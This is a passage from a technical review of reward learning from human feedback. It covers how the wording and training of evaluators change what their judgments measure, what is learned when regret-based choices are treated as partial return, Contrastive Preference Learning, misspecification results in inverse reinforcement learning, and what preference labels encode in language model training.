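People were almost equally satisfied with both chatbots until they learned the result, so their immediate ratings did not reveal the difference. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgment can change what it measures. But people tested only the finished chatbots, and a language model supplied all the training judgments.

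The task was also unusually easy to simulate, because a table listed each product's features. The consequences of advice about a career or an illness take years to appear and depend on many other things, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex cases will need more elaborate simulations. Luck played little part in the outcome, which mostly revealed a fact that the chatbot had misrepresented, so showing the evaluator the true features before the purchase might have worked just as well. The experiment is therefore clearer support for giving evaluators better information than for judging decisions by their results.

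### When the outcome is the better guide

Outcome judgments work better when the evaluator can't assess the decision. A person may not understand why a program chose an unusual chess move or bridge design, but can see who won and whether the bridge stands. If the learner knows more than the evaluator, the result also gives the evaluator new information, and Baron and Hershey accept judging by results in that case. Their cancer test shows the danger of judging the decision instead, since people confidently preferred a useless test.

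The learner can then average out luck over many attempts, provided the scores are numerical and preserve the size of each result. In the gamble, scores of 11 and −10 average 0.5, so the learner can discover that the risk is worth taking without anyone knowing the odds. However, it would need about 1,760 gambles for the average to be two standard errors above zero, whereas an evaluator who knew the odds could tell immediately that the risk was worth taking.

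Comparisons make averaging less useful because they discard the size of each result. Suppose a driver saves a minute by running a red light but crashes once in a thousand times. An evaluator who compares single trips by their results will prefer running the light in 99.9% of comparisons, whether the crash dents a bumper or kills someone. Judging the decision works much better for rare disasters like this, if the evaluator recognises the danger. It also works better when the learner can make only a few attempts or when the consequences arrive too late to use. Designers of language models face a related choice between grading each step of a model's reasoning and grading only its final answer.

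A designer could collect both kinds of judgment, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest, since each supplies information the other lacks. Learning from both would require knowing which kind each answer represents, so evaluators would need to give the kind the designer asked for.

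## How wording and training change what evaluators report

A designer who wants a particular kind of judgment needs evaluators who can give it when asked. Most researchers who study preference models take people's choices as given and look for the formula that fits them best. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead started with a formula and tried to get people to follow it. If a small change to the interface can change which quantity people's answers reflect, then feedback has no fixed meaning, and what it measures depends partly on how the designer asks for it.

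Four of their five experiments used the delivery game throughout, and in the other, participants switched to a new game after the training. As in the original study, participants learned the rewards first, and the learning algorithm received only their choices.

The table shows how often each target quantity correctly predicted people's answers, with and without an attempt to steer people towards it. Accuracy can fall below 50% because people could also answer "same". The last column compares the driving that resulted when an algorithm learned rewards from each group's answers.

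| What changed | Target | People, steered / control | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, steered | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
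| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, game with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

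In all four experiments that involved no chance, the control group's answers fitted regret better than partial return, as in the original delivery-game data. The first control group may have picked up the idea of regret from seeing it on screen while practising. But the later control groups saw only a running score, which is partial return, and their answers still fitted regret better.

Regret's lead was also larger in the later experiments, at 13 to 15 points compared with 7. One likely reason is that both clips in a pair began in the same cell, so people no longer had to allow for different starting points. But a shared starting cell also makes the start values cancel, so we can't use these experiments to distinguish regret from the compromise model that leaves out the start value.

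### Showing people the numbers

In the first experiment, people compared 35 to 50 pairs of clips and answered "Which shows better behavior?" One group saw each clip's partial return, labelled "score". Another saw the best possible score from the clip's starting point, the best score still possible after the moves shown, and the difference between the two, which is regret but was labelled "opportunity cost". The control group saw only the clips.

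Many participants evidently used the numbers, although nobody told them to. Each quantity predicted about three quarters of the answers from people who could see it, compared with roughly half in the control group (p < 0.001 for both).

Some of that increase may come from differences in the clips. Pairs in which one clip ended early made up 46% of those collected from the partial return group and 41% from the regret group, but only 21% from the control group. Many of these pairs are easy to predict, since reaching the destination earns $50.

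The method also has no practical use, because a designer who could calculate a clip's regret would already know the reward function and wouldn't need human feedback. The experiment does show that people readily adopt a measure they are shown.

### Teaching people to calculate

Training is more practical, because evaluators can apply a rule they have learned to tasks where nobody knows the rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group to calculate the "score so far" (partial return) and another to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. When two clips start in the same cell, the one with the higher possible final score has less regret.

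In the corridor, suppose one clip shows the learner taking two steps right from A and another shows it bumping into the wall at A twice. The score so far is −2 in both. After the steps right, the learner is at C and can still earn 9, for a final score of 7. After the bumps, it can still earn 7, for a final score of 5. Someone trained on partial return should answer "same", and someone trained on regret should choose the steps right.

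Participants calculated their quantity for several clips, with corrections, and then practised on 18 pairs: six without guidance, six after a worked example, and six after a warning about what to ignore. In the main task, each person judged 50 pairs, and all three groups covered the same 500. Both kinds of training moved answers significantly towards the target (p < 0.01).

The trained groups also answered a different question, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of wording. Answering that question is closer to doing a sum than to stating a preference. The statistical tests compare individual answers, but only ten people supplied each group's answers, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

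Training may have improved people's understanding of the game as well as teaching them the rule. The researchers excluded participants who failed checks of comprehension and attention: 9 of 19 in the control group, 9 of 19 in the partial return group and 1 of 11 in the regret group. Answers from people trained on regret also fitted partial return a little better than the control group's answers did. But better understanding can't explain the whole effect, because each kind of training produced the closest fit to its own target.

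After the same training, another 30 people learned a different game, in which they flew a spaceship to Earth with new penalties for each move, and compared clips of it. The effect of training on partial return carried over to this game, but training on regret made no detectable difference.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that mental fatigue is the cause. On seven-point scales, people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than people trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and rated themselves worse at calculating the quantity they were trained on (4.6 against 6.0). But 2.4 is close to "very easy", so the difficulty of the calculation seems a better explanation than fatigue. To find the highest possible final score, a person has to work out the best route in an unfamiliar game, whereas calculating the score so far takes only addition.

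Another explanation is that there was little room for improvement, since regret already predicted 73% of the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add that untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed partial return, but the accuracies don't support this, because partial return predicted 86% of the answers from people trained to use it. They also suggest teaching regret as a quick intuitive judgment instead of a calculation, which nobody has yet tested in this game.

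### Changing only the question

The cheapest intervention is to reword the question. Nine people per group saw one of these:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (control)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (aimed at partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (aimed at regret)

The question about immediate outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards partial return (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.69).

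People who answered the question about immediate outcomes still took account of where the van ended up. Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only what a clip showed may likewise have made people look ahead less without stopping them. But the evidence from the van study is thin, because the researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited and settled for nine per group when they couldn't find a tenth who passed the checks for the decision-making question.

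The last experiment added chance, which separates regret from the change in expected return. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random. Entering is a gamble worth taking far from the destination but a mistake close to it, even if the van gets lucky. Each group of ten people answered the control question, the question about decision-making, or a new one: "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers hoped the new wording would make people consider both the reward in the clip and where the van ended up, since both count toward the change in expected return.

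Neither question moved answers significantly towards its target, but the new one moved them significantly towards regret, possibly because "start with" is ambiguous. It can refer to a stretch of driving that has already happened, including any luck, or to a plan for someone about to set off who doesn't yet know where the tunnel leads. Anyone who read it as a plan would judge the decision. The result could also be due to chance, since the researchers made several comparisons with very few people.

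In the control group, the change in expected return predicted 67.8% of answers and regret predicted 65.9%. These figures are too close to favour either, so we can learn little from the control group about how people treat luck when nobody influences them.

### When closer conformity made learning worse

Steering evaluators is meant to help the algorithm learn better rewards. When the algorithm used the model that evaluators were steered toward, steering usually led to near-optimal behaviour more often. But training people on partial return made the learned driving worse, even though it raised the accuracy of the partial return model from 54% to 76%.

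The cause seems to be the additive constant, which is undetermined under partial return unless some clips end early. In the first experiment, the researchers had picked suitable pairs by hand. In the training experiment, they generated clips from random moves to imitate ordinary data collection, and only 72 of the 500 pairs contained a clip that ended before the other. They then added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, labeled by a program that followed partial return exactly. With these pairs added, the partial return model learned better from all three groups' answers.

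That explains why the model had trouble with these clips, but not why untrained people's answers caused less trouble. The reason may be that those answers can still show which direction is better, even when they violate the model's assumption. In the corridor, an evaluator trained on partial return rates two steps right the same as two bumps into the wall, while an untrained evaluator who looks ahead prefers the steps right, which gives the learner a direction to follow.

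Learning also improved after training on regret in the new game and with the question about decision-making, but conformity did not detectably change in either case. Conformity may have shifted too little to detect, or the learning improvements may be noise. The researchers judged those improvements by comparing curves and ran no significance tests, so the learning results are weaker evidence than the changes in people's answers.

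### Answers meant as lessons

Evaluators may also change their answers without any steering, because they know a machine will learn from them. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything, so someone who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero.

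Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half supposedly from other people and half from an AI system. At the end they received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round. In the first experiment, with 213 people in the analysis, about half learned that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did (p = 0.01).

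Participants training an AI could have rejected low offers because a fairer AI would offer them more money later. A second experiment therefore included a group who knew that only other people would face the AI they trained. Of the 335 people in the analysis, 127 trained an AI for themselves, 107 trained one for others and 101 trained none. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the group that trained none (p < 0.001), and the two training groups didn't differ reliably (p = 0.69).

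Rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, so the results may not hold when more money is at stake. The training groups also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, and feeling watched might have made some people stricter about fairness.

The change in behaviour outlasted the training. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments with the same game. When people were invited back for another session and told that their responses would not train an AI, those who had trained one before still rejected low offers more often, which the researchers interpret as a habit. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and nobody asked them about their motives. Kool said there that people may not have been thinking about future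 consequences at all.

Later evidence fits that caution. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including their own, in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned these participants money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later, but across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on working out what would benefit them.

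A learner that treated these rejections as ordinary choices would overestimate how much money people normally give up for fairness. But the rejections may be more useful than everyday behaviour for training an AI to make fair offers, because they show how people want a machine to act. They resemble praise and scolding used as instructions, except that here people paid to give them. Evaluators who compare clips or chatbot replies usually know they are training something, so their answers may also mix what they like with what they think a machine should learn.

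### Preference collection as a survey

Survey researchers have long known that answers depend on the wording of the question, the instructions and the choice of respondents. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue that collecting preferences for language models is partly survey research and should meet the same standards. They argue that it is also partly content moderation, because the answers determine what a model may say. They examined OpenAI's public reports and product documents from 2017 onwards, focusing on how companies select and instruct raters. Raters learn in advance what counts as good behaviour, and the process then filters out or merges their disagreements.

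One of the standards they find lacking is construct validity, meaning that a question measures what it is supposed to measure. The delivery-game experiments are a rare direct test of this, because the researchers knew the rewards and could check answers against each candidate quantity. Answers to the question about decision-making fit regret no more closely than answers about what people preferred, even though the decision-making question looks like a measure of regret.

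Researchers' choices about whose answers to keep can also affect the results. The experiment on wording describes the 27 people who passed the checks, less than half of those who took part. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from language model data, which changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that some answers express no opinion and that people make up others on the spot, so researchers should establish that answers are preferences before combining them.

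Consistency is only a partial test of whether feedback reflects evaluators' own views, because training can produce it. People trained on partial return, which treats the clip with the higher score so far as better, followed that rule closely. But when they were asked how often they agreed with it, their average answer was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). A check for inconsistency wouldn't reveal their reservations.

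### Does steering put words in people's mouths?

One objection to steering evaluators is that it imposes the designer's theory on them. If people naturally look ahead and a designer trains them not to, the data will appear to confirm a model that doesn't describe how people judge without that training.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their goals into answers, not the goals themselves. Someone who wants the van to make money still wants that whether they report which clip has earned more so far or which has better prospects. The researchers also point out that the algorithm has to interpret answers through some preference model. So even if designers leave evaluators alone, the algorithm still applies the designers' model to answers that people gave on a different basis.

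This is a good reply when people have definite goals and the algorithm knows which rule they are using. But their experiments assume that people have definite goals and don't test it. Participants had just learned the rewards as sums of money, and nobody measured whether the training changed what they wanted. Outside the laboratory, evaluators may still be forming a view as they answer, so asking about immediate outcomes could change their goals as well as what they report. The habits people formed while training an AI in the ultimatum game also give reason to doubt that the effects always stay within the task.

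Even with fixed goals, some rules convey less information than others. In the corridor, an evaluator who answers "same" reports partial return correctly, but the designer doesn't learn that one clip leads towards the goal. A rule is easier to justify if people find it natural and it preserves the information the learner needs. Regret does better than partial return on both counts. People trained to use regret agreed with it more, by 6.3 to 4.2 in the original game and 6.6 to 4.8 in the new one, but they had difficulty applying it to a game they had only just learned.

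## What is learned when the algorithm assumes the wrong meaning

Even trained evaluators follow a preference model only loosely, so an algorithm will often learn from choices that people made on a different basis from the one it assumes. What it learns then depends on both how people chose and how the designer assumed they chose. Knox and colleagues analyzed the case that matters most for current practice, in which people choose by regret and the algorithm assumes partial return.

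### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people choose by regret, the segment totals that reproduce their choices are sums of optimal advantages. With enough data, the fitted scoring function g therefore approaches the optimal advantage function, A*. An algorithm that assumes people choose by partial return then adds up these advantages as if they were rewards.

In the corridor, the optimal advantages look nothing like the true rewards, but they have the same best policy:

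1. No advantage is above zero, so no course of behaviour can total more than zero.
2. Every state has at least one action with an advantage of zero. A learner that always takes such an action totals exactly zero, so zero is the best possible return from every state.
3. The value of an action is its own score plus the discounted best return from the next state, which is zero. Its value is therefore just its score.
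4. The actions with the highest value are the ones with an advantage of zero, and these are the optimal actions in the original task.

The discount factor γ drops out in the third step because it only multiplies zero. Choosing the wrong γ does no harm here, although with ordinary rewards it can change the best policy.

Advantages also make learning faster. With the true rewards, a learner at A has no reason to prefer stepping right until it has reached the goal and the effect of the 10 points has spread back. With advantages, it loses a point the first time it steps left. Knox and colleagues show that using advantages as rewards is a case of reward shaping, which changes the reward to guide the learner without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell recommended this particular form in 1999 because it leaves so little to learn. In simulations on 100 grids, Q-learning learned faster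 from advantages fitted to 100,000 simulated choices than from the task's true rewards (p < 0.00003).

This may be why algorithms that assume partial return have worked so well even though regret predicts people's choices better.

### A constant that keeps the learner from finishing

The proof requires the best score in every state to be exactly zero, which is rarely true of a fitted g. Adding a constant to the score of every step doesn't change how segments of equal length compare, so the fitted scores could all be, for example, 1.5 too high.

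| Step | Exact advantage | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| Right from A, B or C | 0 | 1.5 |
| Left from A | −1 | 0.5 |
| Left from B or C | −2 | −0.5 |

Moving from B to C and back now earns 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point per round, while finishing from C earns 1.5 points once. A learner that doesn't discount never finishes, and one that does discount finishes only if γ is below roughly 0.76. The fitted scores still rank right above left in every cell and predict the evaluators' choices perfectly, so the designer couldn't detect the problem from the preference data.

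A positive constant of 1 or less would have been harmless, because every loop in the corridor loses at least one point per step. A negative constant instead makes the learner try to end the task quickly, whether or not it reaches the goal. Suppose the wall beside A is replaced by a pit that subtracts 10 points and ends the task. Stepping into it has an advantage of −18. If the fit lowers every score by 10, walking from A to the goal totals −30 and stepping into the pit totals −28, so the learner chooses the pit.

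Setting the average fitted reward to zero, as Christiano and colleagues did, would not fix this problem. Optimal advantages average less than zero in any data that contain a mistake, so raising the average to zero adds a positive constant to each one. If the data contained each of the corridor's six steps equally often, the constant would be 0.83, close to the point where a learner starts to gain from looping. Christiano and colleagues' own learners avoided the problem only because their behaviour did not affect when an episode ended.

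In practice, fitted scores also contain errors that vary from state to state. Knox and colleagues argued that even then, a learner that adds up the scores will never finish if any loop has a positive total, and will finish if every loop has a negative total. They tested this on 90 grids of at most ten cells. The best policy was to finish in 60 of them and to carry on forever in the other 30. A program chose between segments by regret, and the researchers varied the number of choices (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the program made random errors. In each of the resulting 1,080 runs, they compared a learner that added up the fitted scores with one that took the highest-scoring action.

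The two learners performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the 75 runs where they differed, the loop's sign correctly predicted which learner did better. In the other two, both learners were close to optimal.

The mistake rarely made a difference, but when it did, the cause was clear. The low rate is only mildly reassuring, because the grids were tiny and two learners can perform the same when both perform badly, which is quite possible after ten comparisons. The differences also went in both directions, since a positive loop helps the mistaken learner when the right policy is to carry on forever. Averaging over both kinds of task therefore hides some of the harm in tasks that have a goal to reach. Knox and colleagues could not say what makes a fit produce a positive loop, so a designer can't count on avoiding one.

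### Letting segments run past the end

One remedy is to include steps after the task ends. Once the learner reaches the goal, it stays in a finished state, and the algorithm fixes the score of each further step at zero.

In one corridor segment, the learner finishes from C and then waits for a step. In another, it walks from A to C. Neither segment contains a mistake, so evaluators who judge by regret choose each half the time. With the extra 1.5 points per step, the first segment totals 1.5 and the second totals 3, so the fitted model predicts that they will choose the first only 18% of the time. This error raises the loss, which fitting reduces by moving the constant towards zero.

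Knox and colleagues tested this on 30 larger grids with three-step segments. Including steps after the end moved the best score in each state closer to zero, though not all the way, especially with more data. The learner that added up scores performed significantly better at every dataset size except the smallest, 300 choices. The learner that took the highest-scoring action barely changed, as expected, since a constant doesn't affect its decisions. Knox and colleagues still warn that a fit often contains an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task.

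### Using the advantage directly

If the fitted scores are advantages, the simplest correct way to use them is to take the highest-scoring action in each state, as TAMER does with predicted approval. The learner doesn't have to plan, and because it doesn't add up scores over time, it has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions with positive scores.

The drawback is that advantages depend on how the world works as well as on what the evaluator wants. If a door opened to the left of A and led straight to the goal, the old scores would still mark a step left as a mistake. A learner with the true rewards could work out the new route.

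Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, remove the separate scoring function and fit a policy to the choices. Their method, CPL, relies on a version of reinforcement learning that gives the learner a bonus for keeping its actions random, with a number α setting the size of the bonus. In that version, the best policy and the optimal advantage determine each other:

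π*(a | s) = exp(A*(s, a) / α)

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The advantages differ slightly from the ordinary ones. Every action has a probability below 1, so even the best action has a slightly negative advantage. Substituting the second formula into the regret model gives each segment a score that depends only on the policy:

S(σ) = Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ | sₜ)

If σ⁺ is the segment the evaluator chose and σ⁻ the one they rejected, the loss is

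loss = − Σ log [ exp S(σ⁺) / (exp S(σ⁺) + exp S(σ⁻)) ]

Reducing this loss makes the actions in chosen segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. When α is 1 and each segment is a single step from B, the predicted chance that an evaluator chooses the rightward step equals the policy's probability of taking it. Evaluators who judge by regret choose that step 88% of the time, so the fitted policy takes it 88% of the time.

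The troublesome constant can't arise, because the probabilities in each state have to add up to 1. Adding 1.5 to every log-probability would make them add up to about 4.5.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited choices from evaluators who follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions nobody has judged. To break these ties in favour of actions that appear in the data, the researchers multiply the rejected segment's score by a number between 0 and 1.

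The CPL experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer, and a program that labelled 64-step segments by estimated regret. The main baseline fitted scores under the partial return model, then used reinforcement learning to maximise their total. Because the labels followed regret, the baseline was in effect treating advantage as reward. When the learners received object positions directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the learners worked from images, CPL and the baseline were about equal with few comparisons, but with many comparisons CPL won on four tasks and tied on one. CPL also trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the baseline, and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

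The method compared with CPL also had to learn value functions, which CPL doesn't need. Some of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of learning them, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the mistake alone.

Hejna and colleagues also used the human choices from Kim, Park and colleagues' work on the Preference Transformer, the model whose rewards depend on earlier steps. Because each dataset had only 100 or 500 choices, Hejna and colleagues first trained a model to predict people's choices and used it to label many more pairs. A score of 100 represents expert performance.

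| Robot and number of human choices | Partial return | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, 100 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walking robot, 500 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| One-legged robot, 100 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| One-legged robot, 500 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL did much worse than the others on the second dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the choices there may not follow regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result and didn't test it.

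*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) later used CPL as the basis for learning safe behaviour from stored data, and Lin and Brown used it to learn skills from the choices of many people. Accumulating the exact advantage as a reward leads to an equivalent optimal policy. Lin and Brown state that this is also true of the fitted advantage, but it may not hold there because a fitted advantage can contain a positive loop.

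### Reward mistaken for advantage

The reverse mistake is to assume people choose by regret when they choose by partial return. The fitted scores are then the true rewards, apart from a constant, and a learner that takes the highest-scoring action looks only one step ahead. In the corridor, it finishes from C but wanders at A and B, where both steps score the same.

CPL would have a different problem, because with α at 1 no policy can reproduce the evaluators' choices. Under partial return, finishing from C has to score 10 points more than either step from B. But the probabilities of the two steps from B add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, and its logarithm is at least −0.69. Since the logarithm of a probability can't exceed 0, finishing from C can score at most 0.69 more than that step. CPL would therefore fit the choices poorly, and single-step comparisons would not favor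 either step at B.

For the same reason, Knox and colleagues avoid a fix that subtracts the highest fitted score in each state from all the scores there, making the best score exactly zero. The subtraction removed every difference between the two learners in the 90 small grids, but if people choose by partial return, it destroys the information the learner needs. Both steps at A and both at B would score 0, so wandering between those cells forever would look as good as finishing.

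One of the two mistakes is therefore riskier than the other. Adding up the scores is correct if people choose by partial return, and it often works even if they choose by regret, provided the designer handles endings. Taking the highest score is correct under regret but can fail completely under partial return. This is a reasonable argument for using the older algorithm as a hedge, although human choices in the delivery game were closer to regret, so the hedge protects against the less likely case. It is less clear how much harm the reverse mistake does in practice, because the main simulations by Knox and colleagues never trained one preference model on the other's choices.

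### The other mismatches

The same reasoning applies to scores from live training. Each row of the table gives what the feedback means, and each column gives what the designer assumes it means and how the learner therefore uses the scores.

| Actual meaning | Assumed reward: add up scores | Assumed value: take the top-scoring action | Assumed current advantage: use COACH | Assumed instruction: update the odds |
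|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | No error | Ignores everything after the next step | Later rewards reach earlier actions only through the trace | Treats necessary costs as mistakes |
| Value (Q*) | Counts the same future repeatedly, so loops pay | No error | Right on average, but noisy because poor steps earn praise too | Treats poor steps near the goal as correct |
| Optimal advantage | Right if exact, but a constant error can make it avoid or rush the ending | Right action | Right on average, but learns only from scolding | Learns only from mistakes |
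| Current advantage | Scores shift as the learner improves, which slows learning | Outdated scores can bring back old mistakes | No error | Treats an improvement as the correct action |
| Instruction | Repeats loops of praised steps | Right action, but no measure of how bad a mistake is | Usually right, but a long trace can bring loops back | No error |
| Outcome | Luck averages out of scores but not out of comparisons | A lucky result can promote a bad action for a time | Luck adds noise | Treats lucky mistakes as correct |

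Taking the top-scoring action is the strategy least affected by a wrong assumption about what feedback means, because it needs only a correct ranking of the actions in each state. The main exception is feedback that is truly reward, which doesn't rank actions by their later consequences. But the learner finds out only which actions are good, not what goal they serve. Knox and Stone's myopic robots, for example, got stuck when a route was blocked.

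### How accurate must a model of people be?

No formula will describe human judgement exactly, so several researchers have asked how much error a learner can tolerate. Most of their results concern inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from how they act rather than from their feedback. Those results therefore apply to praise and preferences only by analogy.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives exact conditions under which a learner's model of how a person acts is robust to error. The model is robust to an error if the learner, given unlimited observations of the person's behaviour, still infers a reward function good enough for its purpose. In the weaker version, the inferred function must have the same optimal policies as the true one, while in the stronger version it must rank all policies in the same order.

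| Assumption about people | Errors it tolerates, same optimal policies | Errors it tolerates, same ranking of policies |
|---|---|---|
| They always act optimally | None | None |
| They choose better actions more often, in proportion to exp(βQ*) | Any behaviour that includes every action and favours the best ones | Only a wrong β |
| They maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness | Some, with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

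The middle row fits the pattern in the table of mismatches. A learner that only has to find the best policy can be quite wrong about how strong people's preferences are, as long as it still ranks the best action first. But almost any error in the formula can mislead it if it also has to choose sensibly among imperfect policies.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions affect the world. Skalse and Abate found the discount factor result surprising because designers often choose that factor somewhat arbitrarily. CPL has a similar weakness because it assumes the designer knows the evaluator's discount factor, which Hejna and colleagues admit would be hard to establish. Exact optimal advantages avoid the problem at the planning stage, and this also matters for chat models.

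These theorems require the inferred policies to match exactly, so a slight error in γ counts as a failure even if it hardly changes behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continue this line of work.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how quickly error in the inferred reward grows with error in the learner's model of the person. It shows that, for any dataset from a task with continuous actions, one can construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model in every state, but whose goals the learner gets badly wrong. Such a case is unlikely in practice, because the person's action probabilities have to differ from the model's on exactly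 the actions that appear in the data.

Their second answer is a limit on the damage:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, averaged over the states the person visits. The limit holds if the data determine the reward and if the logarithm of each action's probability is a sufficiently curved, single-peaked function of the reward's parameters. The number c measures that curvature. The second condition means, roughly, that an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that breaks this condition.

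They also tested the idea with ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad. The learner's estimate of the pad's position improved as its model moved closer to how these people flew. But they made each intermediate model by mixing near-optimal flying with a copy of the people's flying, so every change was in the right direction, which may not be true when a model is improved in practice.

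In other simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of behaviour did far more harm than irrational behaviour did. A short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A learner that models this short-sightedness can allow for it, while one that assumes foresight infers that the small reward is worth almost as much as the larger one.

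Designers can also make the preference model account for such errors. *SP3O* lets the evaluator's forecast of future reward be wrong by up to a fixed amount in either direction, though it assumes the rest of its formula is exact.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) distinguishes a literal person, who simply pursues the goal, from a pedagogic person, who acts in a way that reveals it. It compares the mistake of treating a literal person as pedagogic with the reverse mistake. If walking on grass is allowed, a literal person might take either the grass or the pavement, but someone teaching a robot that grass is allowed would walk on the grass. A robot that expects teaching will therefore infer from a walk on the pavement that grass is probably forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was only walking.

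Milli and Dragan prove that taking a teacher literally is never worse than taking a literal person for a teacher, provided the person and the robot share the same payoff:

1. A teacher adapts to the literal robot, so the literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a literal person.
2. The literal robot is the best possible response to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as a robot that expects teaching.

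The argument that praise is safer to treat as plain reward than as a message depends on the assumption that people's teaching works at least as well on the simple learner as behaving literally would. That assumption may not have held in Ho and colleagues' experiments, where people kept praising a reward maximiser that was walking in circles.

In data from 60 people who demonstrated routes across coloured tiles, the literal robot inferred the safe colours slightly more accurately than the pedagogic robot, even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference could be due to chance. One reason is that people vary, and the pedagogic model described only 70% of the would-be teachers better than the literal model did. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy to 90%, which explains only part of its disadvantage.

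Giving that robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan show that better prediction can even lead to worse inference. Suppose people take one action only when they have a certain goal, and another action under either of two goals. A model can predict better by getting the frequency of the first action right, but this doesn't help the learner infer the goal, because that action already reveals it. If the model also misjudges how often people take the second action under each goal, the learner will infer the wrong goal more often. The regret model predicted behaviour better in the delivery game, which is good evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't guarantee that a learner using that model will recover what people want.

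## What preference labels encode in language model training

People who label data for language models usually see one prompt and two replies and pick the better reply. Developers fit a scoring function, called a reward model, to many such choices, using the same logistic formula as Christiano and colleagues. They then train the language model to write replies that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

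### One prompt, two replies

Here the state is the conversation up to and including the prompt, x, and the action is the whole reply, y. If evaluators judge by advantage, their choice depends on

A(x, y₁) − A(x, y₂) = [Q(x, y₁) − V(x)] − [Q(x, y₂) − V(x)] = Q(x, y₁) − Q(x, y₂)

Both replies answer the same prompt, so the prompt's state value V(x) cancels when they are compared. No number of these labels is therefore enough to tell whether evaluators had action values or advantages in mind. The cancellation also helps when an evaluator's standards rise as the model improves. The evaluator will mark both replies down, but the label stays the same if both marks fall by the same amount.

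The labels depend on what Q includes. Q is the reward for the reply plus the discounted value of the conversation that follows. If the conversation ends there, or the evaluator ignores the rest of it, Q is just the reward, and reward, value and advantage all predict the same label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have this case in mind when they write that single-step decisions in language model training effectively remove the differences between preference models. But an evaluator judging a single reply can still consider the next turn, and Q then includes more than the reward.

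Suppose a user asks for a train to Springfield, and there are several Springfields. One reply guesses which one, and the other asks. The guess is worth 2 points immediately but only 1 over the rest of the conversation, because it is often wrong. The question is worth 0 immediately and 6 over the rest of the conversation. An evaluator who counts only the reply itself chooses the guess 88% of the time. One who also counts later turns compares totals of 3 and 6, and chooses the question 95% of the time. The dataset records the choice but not whether the evaluator counted later turns.

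### A discount factor of zero

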